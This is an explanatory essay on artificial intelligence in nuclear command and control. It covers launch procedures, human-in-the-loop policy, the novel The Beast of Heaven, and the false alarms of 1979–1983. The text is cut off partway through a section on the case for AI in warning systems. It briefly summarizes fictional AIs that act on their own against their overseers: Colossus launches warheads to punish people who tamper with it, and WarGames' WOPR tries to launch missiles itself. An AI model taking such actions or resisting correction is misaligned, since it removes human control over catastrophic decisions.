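# Artificial intelligence and nuclear launch decisions in fiction and in policy

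## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where machines take part

Since the Cold War, novelists and filmmakers have imagined computers that hold power over nuclear weapons. Some warn of an attack or advise the people in charge. Others retaliate for a government that can no longer act, or seize the arsenal for themselves. In Victor Kelleher's novel *The Beast of Heaven* (1984), two computers must decide whether to release a nuclear device. Armed forces have used computers for air and missile warning since the 1950s, and are now adding or considering newer kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments promise that people will still decide whether to launch. How much that promise covers depends on the steps before and after the decision, and on how much of that work machines already do.

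Hays (2026) argues in *On the Precipice* that most people, including many policymakers, base their idea of how a nuclear launch is ordered on films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames*. Specialists call the real system nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and passes on the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, estimates that the American system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard it must meet as an "always/never" rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never go off by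 accident or without that order. These demands can conflict, because a change that makes a launch quicker under attack can also remove an obstacle to a mistaken one.

### Why minutes matter

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat is not credible if an enemy could destroy the weapons, or the people and radios that control them, in a single attack. States therefore build a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has hit them. Once two rivals both have this capability, neither can avoid destruction by attacking first.

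In principle this should reduce the pressure to act quickly in a crisis, because a government sure of its second strike can wait. American submarines might survive an attack on US territory, and bombers can leave their bases early, but missile silos and many command posts can't move. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the United States wants to retaliate before an attack degrades its weapons or, worse, its command system, it has to detect, assess, decide and launch within the flight time of the incoming missiles. This is the argument for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed.

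Whether the United States would actually do this is unclear, and deliberately so. Hays lists two alternatives, launching after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack before replying, and notes that American plans contain elements of all three. (He calls launching after the first detonations "launch under attack," a phrase other writers use for any launch while enemy missiles are still in the air.)

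Critics of the prompt launch option point to the false warnings of the Cold War and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president is always free to wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They also argue that being able either to launch promptly or to wait strengthens deterrence. How much harm the option does depends on whether a president with a few minutes to decide would feel free to wait, or whether having a prompt launch plan would make waiting feel like losing.

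AI can also add to this pressure without touching the launch system. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, summarizes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing on what might happen if AI helped the United States find and track mobile missile launchers. The technology would only need to weaken the credibility of a rival's second strike (how likely the United States thinks the rival is to carry it out), even if it could not destroy the rival's ability to strike back. Leaders who doubt that their launchers will survive have a reason to fire early. According to the same report, better reconnaissance could also help by giving mistrustful governments more reliable information about each other.

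### Rules, learning and language

The word "AI" covers software that works in very different ways, and an argument about one kind may not hold for another.

In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions in advance. For example, a program might raise an alert when a heat source passes a certain brightness and moves along a certain path. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, place missile early warning in this category and note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could predict and verify.

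In machine learning, engineers supply examples, and the program finds patterns in them that nobody specified. This helps with messy signals that fixed rules can't handle, but it makes the output harder to explain, and the system often needs retraining when its surroundings change. Machine learning is awkward to apply to nuclear war because there are plenty of recordings of test launches but none of a large nuclear attack.

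A large language model is a machine learning system trained on vast amounts of text. It can answer questions and carry out tasks in language, such as summarizing intelligence reports or drafting options for a commander. These tasks are very different from detecting a missile in radar clutter.

Fiction tends to combine these functions in a single computer that watches the radar, talks with its operators and chooses the targets. Policy debate can also blur the differences between them. The claim that "AI is already part of nuclear command" is true if rule-based warning software counts as AI, but one can infer almost nothing from it about whether a language model is advising anyone.

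### From the first sensor to the last crew

If Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, they would take around 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines closer to the American coast might take half that time.

Satellites first detect the heat of the missiles' engines within minutes of liftoff, and radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missiles. The warning system uses two independent sources that rely on different physics, usually infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not by itself mistaken for an attack. Machines have done much of this work for decades. In the 1950s an air-defense network called SAGE used large computers to turn radar data into tracks of approaching aircraft. The missile-warning radars that followed filtered clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellites automatically distinguished missile plumes from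 the background.

Defense organizations are also introducing newer software at this step. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings. At the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command, a system called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators once had to view separately. People still validate what the warning system reports.

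Assessment overlaps with detection. Staff use a series of scripted conference calls to work out whether the warning is real and what the missiles threaten. They examine the data in the early calls. If the warning still appears real, a missile attack conference brings together the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces.

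Most proposals here concern decision support, software that sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options to the people who decide. Hays describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions almost in real time, and suggests that clearer warning data could leave leaders more time to confer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a 2025 workshop where specialists worried that quick machine analysis may encourage people to decide faster, so that the minutes saved are lost. They also pointed out that changes in doctrine or organization could give leaders more time, perhaps at less risk, and that nobody has properly compared the alternatives.

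Under American policy, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote this rule down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

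A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football," which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. Some analysts estimate that detection and the mechanical steps would leave the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. That limit applies only to a launch before the enemy's missiles land. American policy also allows the president to wait until after they land or to use nuclear weapons first, and neither choice has the same deadline.

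No public plan gives software a part in the launch decision itself, but software could help prepare the options the decision-maker chooses from. Workshop participants rated planning, targeting and decision support as riskier uses of AI than maintenance or sorting warning data, partly because reliable data about an adversary's intentions is scarce.

After choosing, the president proves their identity by reading out codes from a card called the "biscuit." The codes do not give anyone else a vote. The Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM then turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it over several routes at once, including satellites, radio and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines.

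AI could help this network detect jamming and find another route. Hays rates this use as a medium risk because software that rearranges the links in a crisis might cut out an official who was supposed to be on the line, shifting authority without anyone deciding to. If the United States loses its ground command posts, an officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules, and the aircraft's crew can send launch commands to the silos. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system, to prepare for a similar loss.

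Finally, crews carry out the order. They check the message against sealed codes, and at least two people must act because no one knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorized code. After launch, commanders can call back a bomber but not a missile. Software could improve code checks or detect tampering. It could also speed up a stage that engineers deliberately made slow to give people a last chance to notice that something is wrong.

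### In, on and out of the loop

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons describe where a human stands in relation to a "loop." The term comes from broader debates about autonomous weapons, and the usual reference is Directive 3000.09, which the US Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

A human is in the loop when a weapon needs "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets," according to the Defense Department's 2012 wording, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). A human is on the loop when operators can monitor the weapon and halt an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on autonomous weapons. A human is out of the loop when the weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.

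The directive itself does not use the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2023 version, has said that the word wrongly suggests a person watching a weapon continuously until impact, which is often impossible. Saalman traces how the department came to speak of "human judgment" for conventional weapons and "human control" for nuclear ones. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

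When a nuclear launch system has a human in the loop, it cannot take an action unless a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Machine authority is the power of a machine to decide on or trigger nuclear use without a person's approval. Any use of these terms has to specify the action, because a president can be in the loop for the launch while the program that filters the radar returns runs with nobody in its loop. Since 2022, the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. "Informing" is a broad term, and the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition or guideline for what it would require of warning or advisory software.

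### What the public record shows

The record is fullest for the United States. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the government's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly. Yet Hays finds no explicit policy decision to use AI at the points where critical nuclear decisions are made.

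Beyond stated policy, much of what is said about AI in nuclear forces is informed guesswork. The 2025 workshop, an unclassified meeting of 30 specialists, concluded that the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, is "likely exploring" machine learning, and may or may not be considering systems that generate text. Mishra and Reiner go a little further, describing Pathfinder as machine learning that already feeds NORAD's warning picture. Both accounts could be right if machine learning helps prepare the data and fixed rules still identify a launch, but neither establishes this. Adoption is slow because much of the equipment is too old to run modern AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and replacing this equipment between 2025 and 2034, and the Pentagon will have to make choices about AI as it does so.

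China publishes the principles of its nuclear policy but few details. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and mentions work on early warning, command and control, and "rapid response." Most other information comes from outside analysts, who believe that the Central Military Commission, the body at the top of the armed forces, holds nuclear authority and would probably send a launch order straight to the launch units. Saalman lists signs of AI work close to this system. A state aerospace company began studying deep learning, a form of machine learning, for target recognition in 2015, and an air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. Saalman's examples are all research projects and purchases. It is reasonable to infer that China would use such tools in nuclear warning, but none of the examples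 shows AI taking part in a launch decision.

There is even less evidence about Russia. In its national report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia described human judgment as decisive in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. That description does not specify what software Russian warning centers use. Perimeter shows that Soviet planners were willing to automate part of retaliation, but it is weak evidence about Russia's use of machine learning today. Rival governments have to plan without that information. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that, in a crisis, states might act on the belief that an adversary had already connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system, whether or not it was true.

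## The Beast of Heaven: two computers that decide whether to use the bomb

In Victor Kelleher's novel *The Beast of Heaven*, two computers decide whether to use the bomb, and no government remains to reverse their decision. Under American policy, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and an adviser's software can at most influence that choice. Kelleher, a London-born teacher, spent about twenty years in Africa before emigrating to New Zealand and then Australia. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Kelleher, Victor*, he wrote most of his science fiction for young adults but aimed this novel primarily at adults.

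### A ruined earth and an unfinished debate

*Beauty and Desolation*, Yvonne Rousseau's 1984 review of the novel, describes a world destroyed by nuclear war in 2027. A hundred thousand years later, a small band of nomads called the Gatherers crosses plains of rock and dust in search of food and shelter. They share the land with the beast of the title, the Houndin, a huge horned creature that eats dust, has hands, and cannot tolerate any life independent of itself. According to a bookseller's blurb on ValoreBooks, the beast "both sustains and destroys" the tribe.

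In the Gatherers' religion, the people who came before them, the "Ancients," were wholly good and prepared the world with the Gatherers' welfare in mind. The Gatherers even regard the Houndin as a gift from the Ancients, sent to remove Gatherers whose lives were "complete."

Programmers among these Ancients left two artificial intelligences underground, computers A and Z. The synopsis in Worlds Without End's *The Beast of Heaven* calls the project A2Z. The programmers modeled each computer's personality on a human archetype and assigned the pair to decide whether to release a nuclear device. The computers never finished their debate, and the device is still ready for when they resume. They have been thinking since the war without pause or sensory input. Rousseau describes this as a long torment that has reduced each computer to its original archetype, so that they now resemble an angel and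 a demon.

The Gatherers reach the computers' shelter and restart the debate about the "distinguishing feature of human history." The computers must decide what to do with the device based on their answer. The Houndin is there when they decide.

Rousseau doesn't reveal the ending, but she calls the answer to the computers' question "dreadful" and writes that it also settles a question the Gatherers had been asking. She hints that it taints what had seemed the finest achievements of playwrights and poets, which may mean that the case against humanity rests on its art as well as its wars.

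### Prizes, reviews and an argument in print

University of Queensland Press published the novel in 1984. The next year it won a Ditmar Award, which Australia's national science fiction convention presents. (The SF Encyclopedia dates the book to 1985, perhaps because of its American release. Author Wars' *The Beast of Heaven* reproduces a note that American buyers seem to have received the Australian edition with a sticker on it. The organizers of the 1985 convention, in Advention '85's *Ditmar nomination form for 1984*, invited nominations only for work published during 1984.)

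Other Australian science fiction writers reviewed and debated the book. George Turner, who had won the previous year's Ditmar according to SF Encyclopedia's *Ditmar Award*, reviewed it for the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* under the headline "Beastly Nature of Man's Destiny." Damien Broderick, the 1981 winner, joined a debate about it in *Science Fiction: A Review of Speculative Literature*. Van Ikin, a young academic, had founded the journal in 1977 to show that science fiction could be literature, according to AustLit, a database of Australian writing.

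The journal printed the six-page exchange in 1985 as "The Beast of Heaven: Debate Continues." AustLit's *Science Fiction* record lists four contributors, Kelleher, Broderick, Stephen Hitchings and Diane Southgate Fox, but doesn't summarize their arguments. The title implies that the dispute had started earlier. Ikin had already discussed the novel in a 1984 column in the same journal, which AustLit's *The Beast of Heaven* lists under criticism.

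The publisher reprinted the book in 1986 and 1995 and moved it to its young adult list. A German translation came out in 1994.

The surviving descriptions of the novel suggest different explanations for what has gone wrong underground. The SF Encyclopedia mentions a computer program that "may be running amok." In Rousseau's account, though, A and Z are still doing the job their programmers gave them. If she is right, the problem is the job itself, and repairing the computers would not help much.

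### What the programmers handed over

A government can delegate a nuclear decision to a machine while keeping most of the judgment for itself. In an automatic retaliation system, for example, leaders decide in advance what the response will be and what conditions will trigger it, and the machine checks whether those conditions are met.

Kelleher's programmers handed over much more. They gave the computers a weapon and a topic for debate, and left the outcome open. The computers have very extensive authority, since no person approves the weapon's release or has decided what would justify it.

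They also gave this authority to particular machines. An American president's authority belongs to the office, so when a president dies, it passes to a successor, who can change the plans. Computers A and Z have no successors, and Rousseau does not mention anyone above them.

The programmers used two computers with opposing personalities, which looks like a safeguard. Real nuclear forces also rely on pairs of warning sensors and pairs of people in launch crews, but a pair is useful only when its members are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

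A and Z differ in temperament, but the same programmers gave them the same question, and both have spent the same ages in isolation. Either may expose a weak argument by the other, but neither has a reason to object that the question itself is a bad one. The ValoreBooks blurb compares the situation to "an apocalyptic chess game." If the computers are trying to win, as chess players do, one could win the argument without being right.

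### The trouble with a "distinguishing feature"

A judge trying to find what distinguishes human history would have to list human traits and cross out every one that other animals share. Rousseau objects that this is reductive, because it crosses out much of what is best in people. Cooperation, affection and altruism would be crossed out, since many animals show them.

The traits that remain may be unflattering. Rousseau cites the philosopher Mary Midgley, who suggested in *Beast and Man* that humans might be exceptional for their ferocity and their preoccupation with sex. Despite apes' reputation for lust, gorillas take so little interest in sex that Robert Ardrey, a popular writer on animal behavior, concluded the species must be in decline.

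The same method could also make humanity look too good. If zoologists found another species that waged organized war, war would no longer be a distinguishing human trait, and the case against humanity would weaken even though no human had behaved any better. The verdict, and therefore people's lives, would depend on which animals the judge had chosen for comparison.

Still, the programmers' question has some merit. Someone who wonders what the world would lose if humanity disappeared might reasonably look for what only humans have. Mathematics and poetry would probably disappear too, while affection would continue among other animals.

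But this argument is about losing a kind of virtue, while a nuclear device kills particular people. A Gatherer's love for a child is not worth less because elephants love their calves. The argument also assumes that other animals survive to carry on the shared virtues, which is far from certain in a world of rock and dust.

Even a fair answer would not settle whether the computers should release the device. If they agreed that the distinguishing feature of human history was cruelty, they would still need another premise, such as "a species with a bad distinguishing feature should be destroyed." The decision depends mostly on that premise, which is much harder to defend than any claim about history. If the programmers wrote it into the assignment, neither computer has to defend it.

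Rousseau's objection is to the fictional programmers. She thinks Kelleher is "well aware" of the problem, and she calls the spirit of his book "counter-reductive," pointing to the beauty he finds in its ruined landscape.

### Evidence that ends in 2027

If the computers have had no sensory input since the war, all their information about humanity is a hundred thousand years old. That is about twenty times the age of the earliest known writing, which dates from roughly 5,000 years ago. The computers are about to decide what happens to the Gatherers, but their evidence would concern only the Gatherers' remote ancestors.

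The ValoreBooks blurb instead describes linked computers that observe the tribe's journey. Both descriptions could be accurate if A and Z can sense the outside world again once the Gatherers restart them. But this new evidence might not help the tribe much, because the debate is about all of human history, and the conduct of a few gentle nomads would be a tiny part of a record that includes a nuclear war.

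The isolation has affected the judges too. In Rousseau's account, all that thinking has narrowed A and Z, reducing each to a single principle. This complicates the familiar advice to give the people in charge of nuclear decisions more time. A president facing a missile attack would plainly welcome it, and extra time is useful to a decision-maker who can check the sensors again, call someone or reconsider the question. Kelleher's computers could do none of these things while they waited, and after a thousand centuries they are no better informed than when they started.

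### Nobody left to overrule them

Other novelists of the period left a person able to refuse. *Nuclear Holocausts*, Brians's annotated bibliography of fiction about atomic war, summarizes Dennis Jones's *Rubicon One* (1983). In the novel, a Pentagon supercomputer advises a first strike, but the president ignores the advice and tries to gain time for negotiation. The computer provides decision support, and bad advice from it does no harm as long as the president feels able to reject it.

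A and Z make the decision themselves rather than advising someone else. Their programmers died long ago, and Rousseau mentions no one else who could countermand it. They therefore do not need to fight for control, as the supercomputer does in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) when it launches warheads to punish people who tamper with it.

The debate resumes only when the Gatherers restart it, so in a loose sense a human action comes before any release of the device. But nothing in Rousseau's account suggests that the Gatherers can approve or veto the result. Restarting the debate would satisfy a rule that required only "human involvement" in a launch, but it does not put the Gatherers in the loop for the release itself.

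Their religion makes them even less likely to intervene. They believe a deadly animal is a kindness from the Ancients, so they have little reason to suspect a machine the Ancients also made.

Forgetting is a common theme in fiction set after a nuclear war. Brians describes Denis Johnson's *Fiskadoro* (1985), in which most of the characters do not know the war happened, although one very old woman still remembers the fall of Saigon. In Kelleher's world, after a hundred thousand years, no such witness is left to tell the Gatherers what the programmers wanted.

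Using the bomb no longer seems to serve any purpose. If the programmers meant it as a threat, it stopped deterring anyone when the last person who knew about it died. If they meant it to punish humanity for its history, it would now punish people who had no part in that history.

### How real delegation compares

The question about a "distinguishing feature" is an extreme case of a routine engineering practice, which is to give a machine a narrower question than the one people care about because the machine can answer it. A rule-based warning program checks whether a heat source fits a pattern, while the officers who use it want to know whether their country is under attack. This works well until someone treats the program's answer as an answer to the officers' question. Kelleher's programmers replaced "Should anyone release this device?" with a question about history and left no one who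 could notice the difference.

Out-of-date information is also an ordinary problem. Planners write the war plans in the president's briefcase before a crisis arises, so they have to guess at its circumstances. The training examples for a machine learning system can go out of date in the same way. People can revise the plans or the examples, provided that they notice the problem in time.

In real life, too, orders outlive the people who gave them. The 1948 rule on presidential authority is still in force, and a land mine can kill someone decades after a war. A president could change the rule tomorrow, but the mine will explode when someone steps on it, whatever anyone has since decided. Although Computers A and Z can argue about philosophy, they are much more like the mine than the rule.

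Unlike the computers in *The Beast of Heaven*, no known military system judges whether humanity deserves to survive. Warning systems deal with factual questions, such as whether a missile has been launched and where it will land. Even an automatic retaliation system carries out a decision that leaders have already made about an enemy. In 1984, computers that could debate human nature existed only in fiction. A large language model can now write both sides of that debate in seconds, but no government has announced a plan to let the outcome of such a debate control a weapon.

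Kelleher's device is also far more durable than a real arsenal. The Pentagon has to keep paying for people and parts to maintain its nuclear command equipment. If everyone walked away, the equipment would fail long before their descendants could come to worship its designers as gods. Real forces are more likely to face a smaller version of the problem, in which, after a few decades, the staff still maintain a program but none of them remembers why its designers chose its rules.

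## Warning systems and false alarms

Kelleher's two computers have the authority to use the bomb, but a machine without that authority could still help to start a nuclear war by passing on an order that nobody gave or by showing officers an attack that isn't happening. The plots of two well-known stories from the Cold War depend on these errors.

In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, American radar picks up an unidentified aircraft, and bombers fly to holding points outside Soviet territory as a precaution. The sensors work, and the officers correctly identify the aircraft as an airliner that has strayed off course. Then a component fails in the equipment that transmits orders, and one group of bombers receives the code to attack. Under the "fail-safe" rule, bombers turn back unless they receive a positive order to go on. This prevents a radio failure from starting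 a war, but it does not protect against a fault that produces an order. Soviet jamming stops the crews from checking the code. Once past the holding point, they follow their training and ignore any voice that calls them back, even the president's, because an enemy could imitate it. They destroy Moscow, and the president then has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leaders that the attack was an accident.

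The film *WarGames* (1983) is about a false warning. A teenage hacker looking for unreleased computer games breaks into a military computer called the WOPR and picks "Global Thermonuclear War." The Air Force has recently given this computer control of its missile silos because too many officers refused to turn their keys in a drill. The WOPR runs the war as a simulation, but the output appears on the main screens at NORAD, where officers take it for a Soviet attack. They soon learn that it is a simulation, but the program keeps running and shows more Soviet forces that do not exist. The false warning occurs because the designers put nothing between the simulation and the live warning display, not because any equipment fails. When the screens show missiles landing all over the United States, the general in charge holds off retaliating until bases that should have been destroyed answer his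 call. The computer then tries to launch the missiles itself, and stops only after it has run through every version of the war without finding a winner.

### November 1979: a test on the live display

NORAD had already had a false alarm much like the first one in the film. On November 9, 1979, screens at its underground headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. The system automatically sent the same warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode in a memo to President Jimmy Carter. Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded the memo with a short summary in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

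A test scenario had entered the live warning display. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could see data directly from some sensors as well as NORAD's processed data. Within a minute they noticed that the two did not match. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches or missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, they had judged the attack false, and nobody convened the higher conference that includes the president.

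Ten fighters still took off, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president on board. Brown told Carter that commanders had not raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

Software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display," according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary. The collection corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The Air Force moved the testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency.

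Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD used to check its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators, traced the alarms of June 1980 to an integrated circuit that began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The circuit, which cost about 46 cents, was in the equipment that turned the results of the sensor analysis into messages, not in the computer that did the analysis. In *Fail-Safe*,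 a part also breaks after the analysis has come out right, but it garbles an order rather than a warning.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night of June 3 from declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. Eastern time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's display cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. At 2:31 SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 the Pentagon's showed 200 submarine-launched ones. Soon afterward a display showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

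Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors themselves showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and each post was seeing a different attack.

Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes, longer than a land-based missile takes to arrive. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40. Nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference anyway, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater say the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous." In his view the officers were following checklists, none of which covered a display that nobody trusted.

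On June 6, 1980, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack warning recurred. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), sent to the president's staff that day, described the data as almost identical to the earlier data. Although SAC had learned three days before that the system was producing errors, it again sent its crews to their aircraft and took about 17 minutes to end the alert.

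The most useful repairs were simple. NORAD added a display of the messages it was sending to other command posts, which it previously had no way to see, and changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack report. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Some of the failure remained unexplained. Brown told Carter that engineers could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Podvig points out that stray 2s don't explain a display of 9,000 missiles during a brief glitch on May 28.

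Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. About five years later, GAO (1985) told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The senators have the better case about war, since starting an engine is easy to reverse and many steps from a launch. But the timing of the alarms was fairly lucky. The National Security Archive summarizes criticism by Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, who argues that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a serious crisis could have made officers more nervous and led them to launch the bombers or do something worse.

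Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, recalled that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Podvig connects them with June 3, 1980, which fits the hour and the sudden jump in numbers better.

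### September 1983: five missiles

Soviet false alarms are harder to reconstruct because almost no documents are available, so *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. It describes close counterparts to both American stories. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centers an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognized the order as a mistake. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff in Moscow. An army command center canceled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

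The best-known Soviet alarm came on the night of September 26, 1983, at the command center for the early-warning satellites. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw the word "launch" on a large red screen. In the 2013 BBC interview *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that the computer reported four more launches, changed the alert to "missile strike" and rated its reliability as "highest."

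Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The visual picture from the satellites did not show the launches, and another group of operators told him that they had registered no missiles. He also doubted the alarm because an American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and the satellite system had been in official service for less than a year. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. No rule set a deadline for his report, but he knew that every second he spent thinking left the leadership with less time. He told the BBC that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

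A commission later found that the software had misread the satellites' signal in difficult lighting. TIME, which interviewed Petrov, reported that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Podvig's evidence suggests that the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and that Petrov's contribution was to tell his superiors it was wrong. In the popular version, which the BBC's article repeats, he prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from them. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning alone. At most, its leaders would probably have issued a "preliminary command" that made the launch network ready, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig concludes that the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated," although Petrov still made the right call with poor information and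 under great pressure.

### Why an alarm is usually false

Even when a warning system is accurate, nearly all its alarms can be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack occurs in 1 of every 100,000 periods, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. In 10 million periods there would be 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

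Detecting the one attack in 100 that the system misses would barely change the chance that an alarm is real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would help far more, but there would still be about 100 false alarms alongside the 99 real ones, so any given alarm would be about as likely to be false as real.

| Arrangement (10 million periods, 100 attacks) | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
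|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| One detector, 1 in 100,000 false-alarm rate | 99 | 100 | about 50% |
| Two detectors that must agree, 0.1% each, unrelated errors | 98 | 10 | about 91% |
| The same two detectors, sharing a tenth of their false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | about 9% |

The warning system pairs satellites with radars because two unrelated faults rarely happen at once. If each detector gives a false alarm in one quiet period out of a thousand, both will do so in only one out of a million. However, requiring both to agree means missing two attacks in a hundred instead of one, and most of the reduction in false alarms disappears if the detectors share even a modest part of their errors.

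In June 1980 the direct sensor feeds were independent of the faulty circuit, and they showed that the alarm was false. The NORAD displays at the different command posts all received their messages through the same equipment, so several screens showing an attack amounted to one piece of evidence. The fault was detectable from the displays alone only because the errors were random and the numbers disagreed. A fault that sent every post the same plausible number would have been harder to dismiss.

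The chance of an attack also changes with events. If a crisis made an attack a hundred times likelier, so that it occurred in 1 of 1,000 periods, an alarm from the first detector in the table would be real about 50% of the time instead of 1%, even though the detector would be no more accurate. Petrov reasoned similarly when he asked whether an American attack made sense that night. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the judgment depend on how frightened people already are.

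Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held in 1979 and the first half of 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. None of the 147 concerned an actual attack, though four led to a threat assessment conference.

The same rarity makes it hard to train and test a machine learning system. If an attack came in 1 of 100,000 periods, a program that always answered "no attack" would be right 99.999% of the time but would never detect an attack. Engineers can correct for this by adding simulated attacks to the training examples, but a simulation contains only what its designers expect an attack to look like. Years of peacetime data can show how often a program raises a false alarm, but nobody can measure whether it would catch 99% of real attacks, because there have been no real attacks to test it on.

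### The case for AI in early warning

Supporters of AI can point out that leaving warning systems unchanged is also risky. The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 happened with older computers and human operators. Today's sensors collect far more data than a person can read, so a reading that shows an alarm to be false may go unread.

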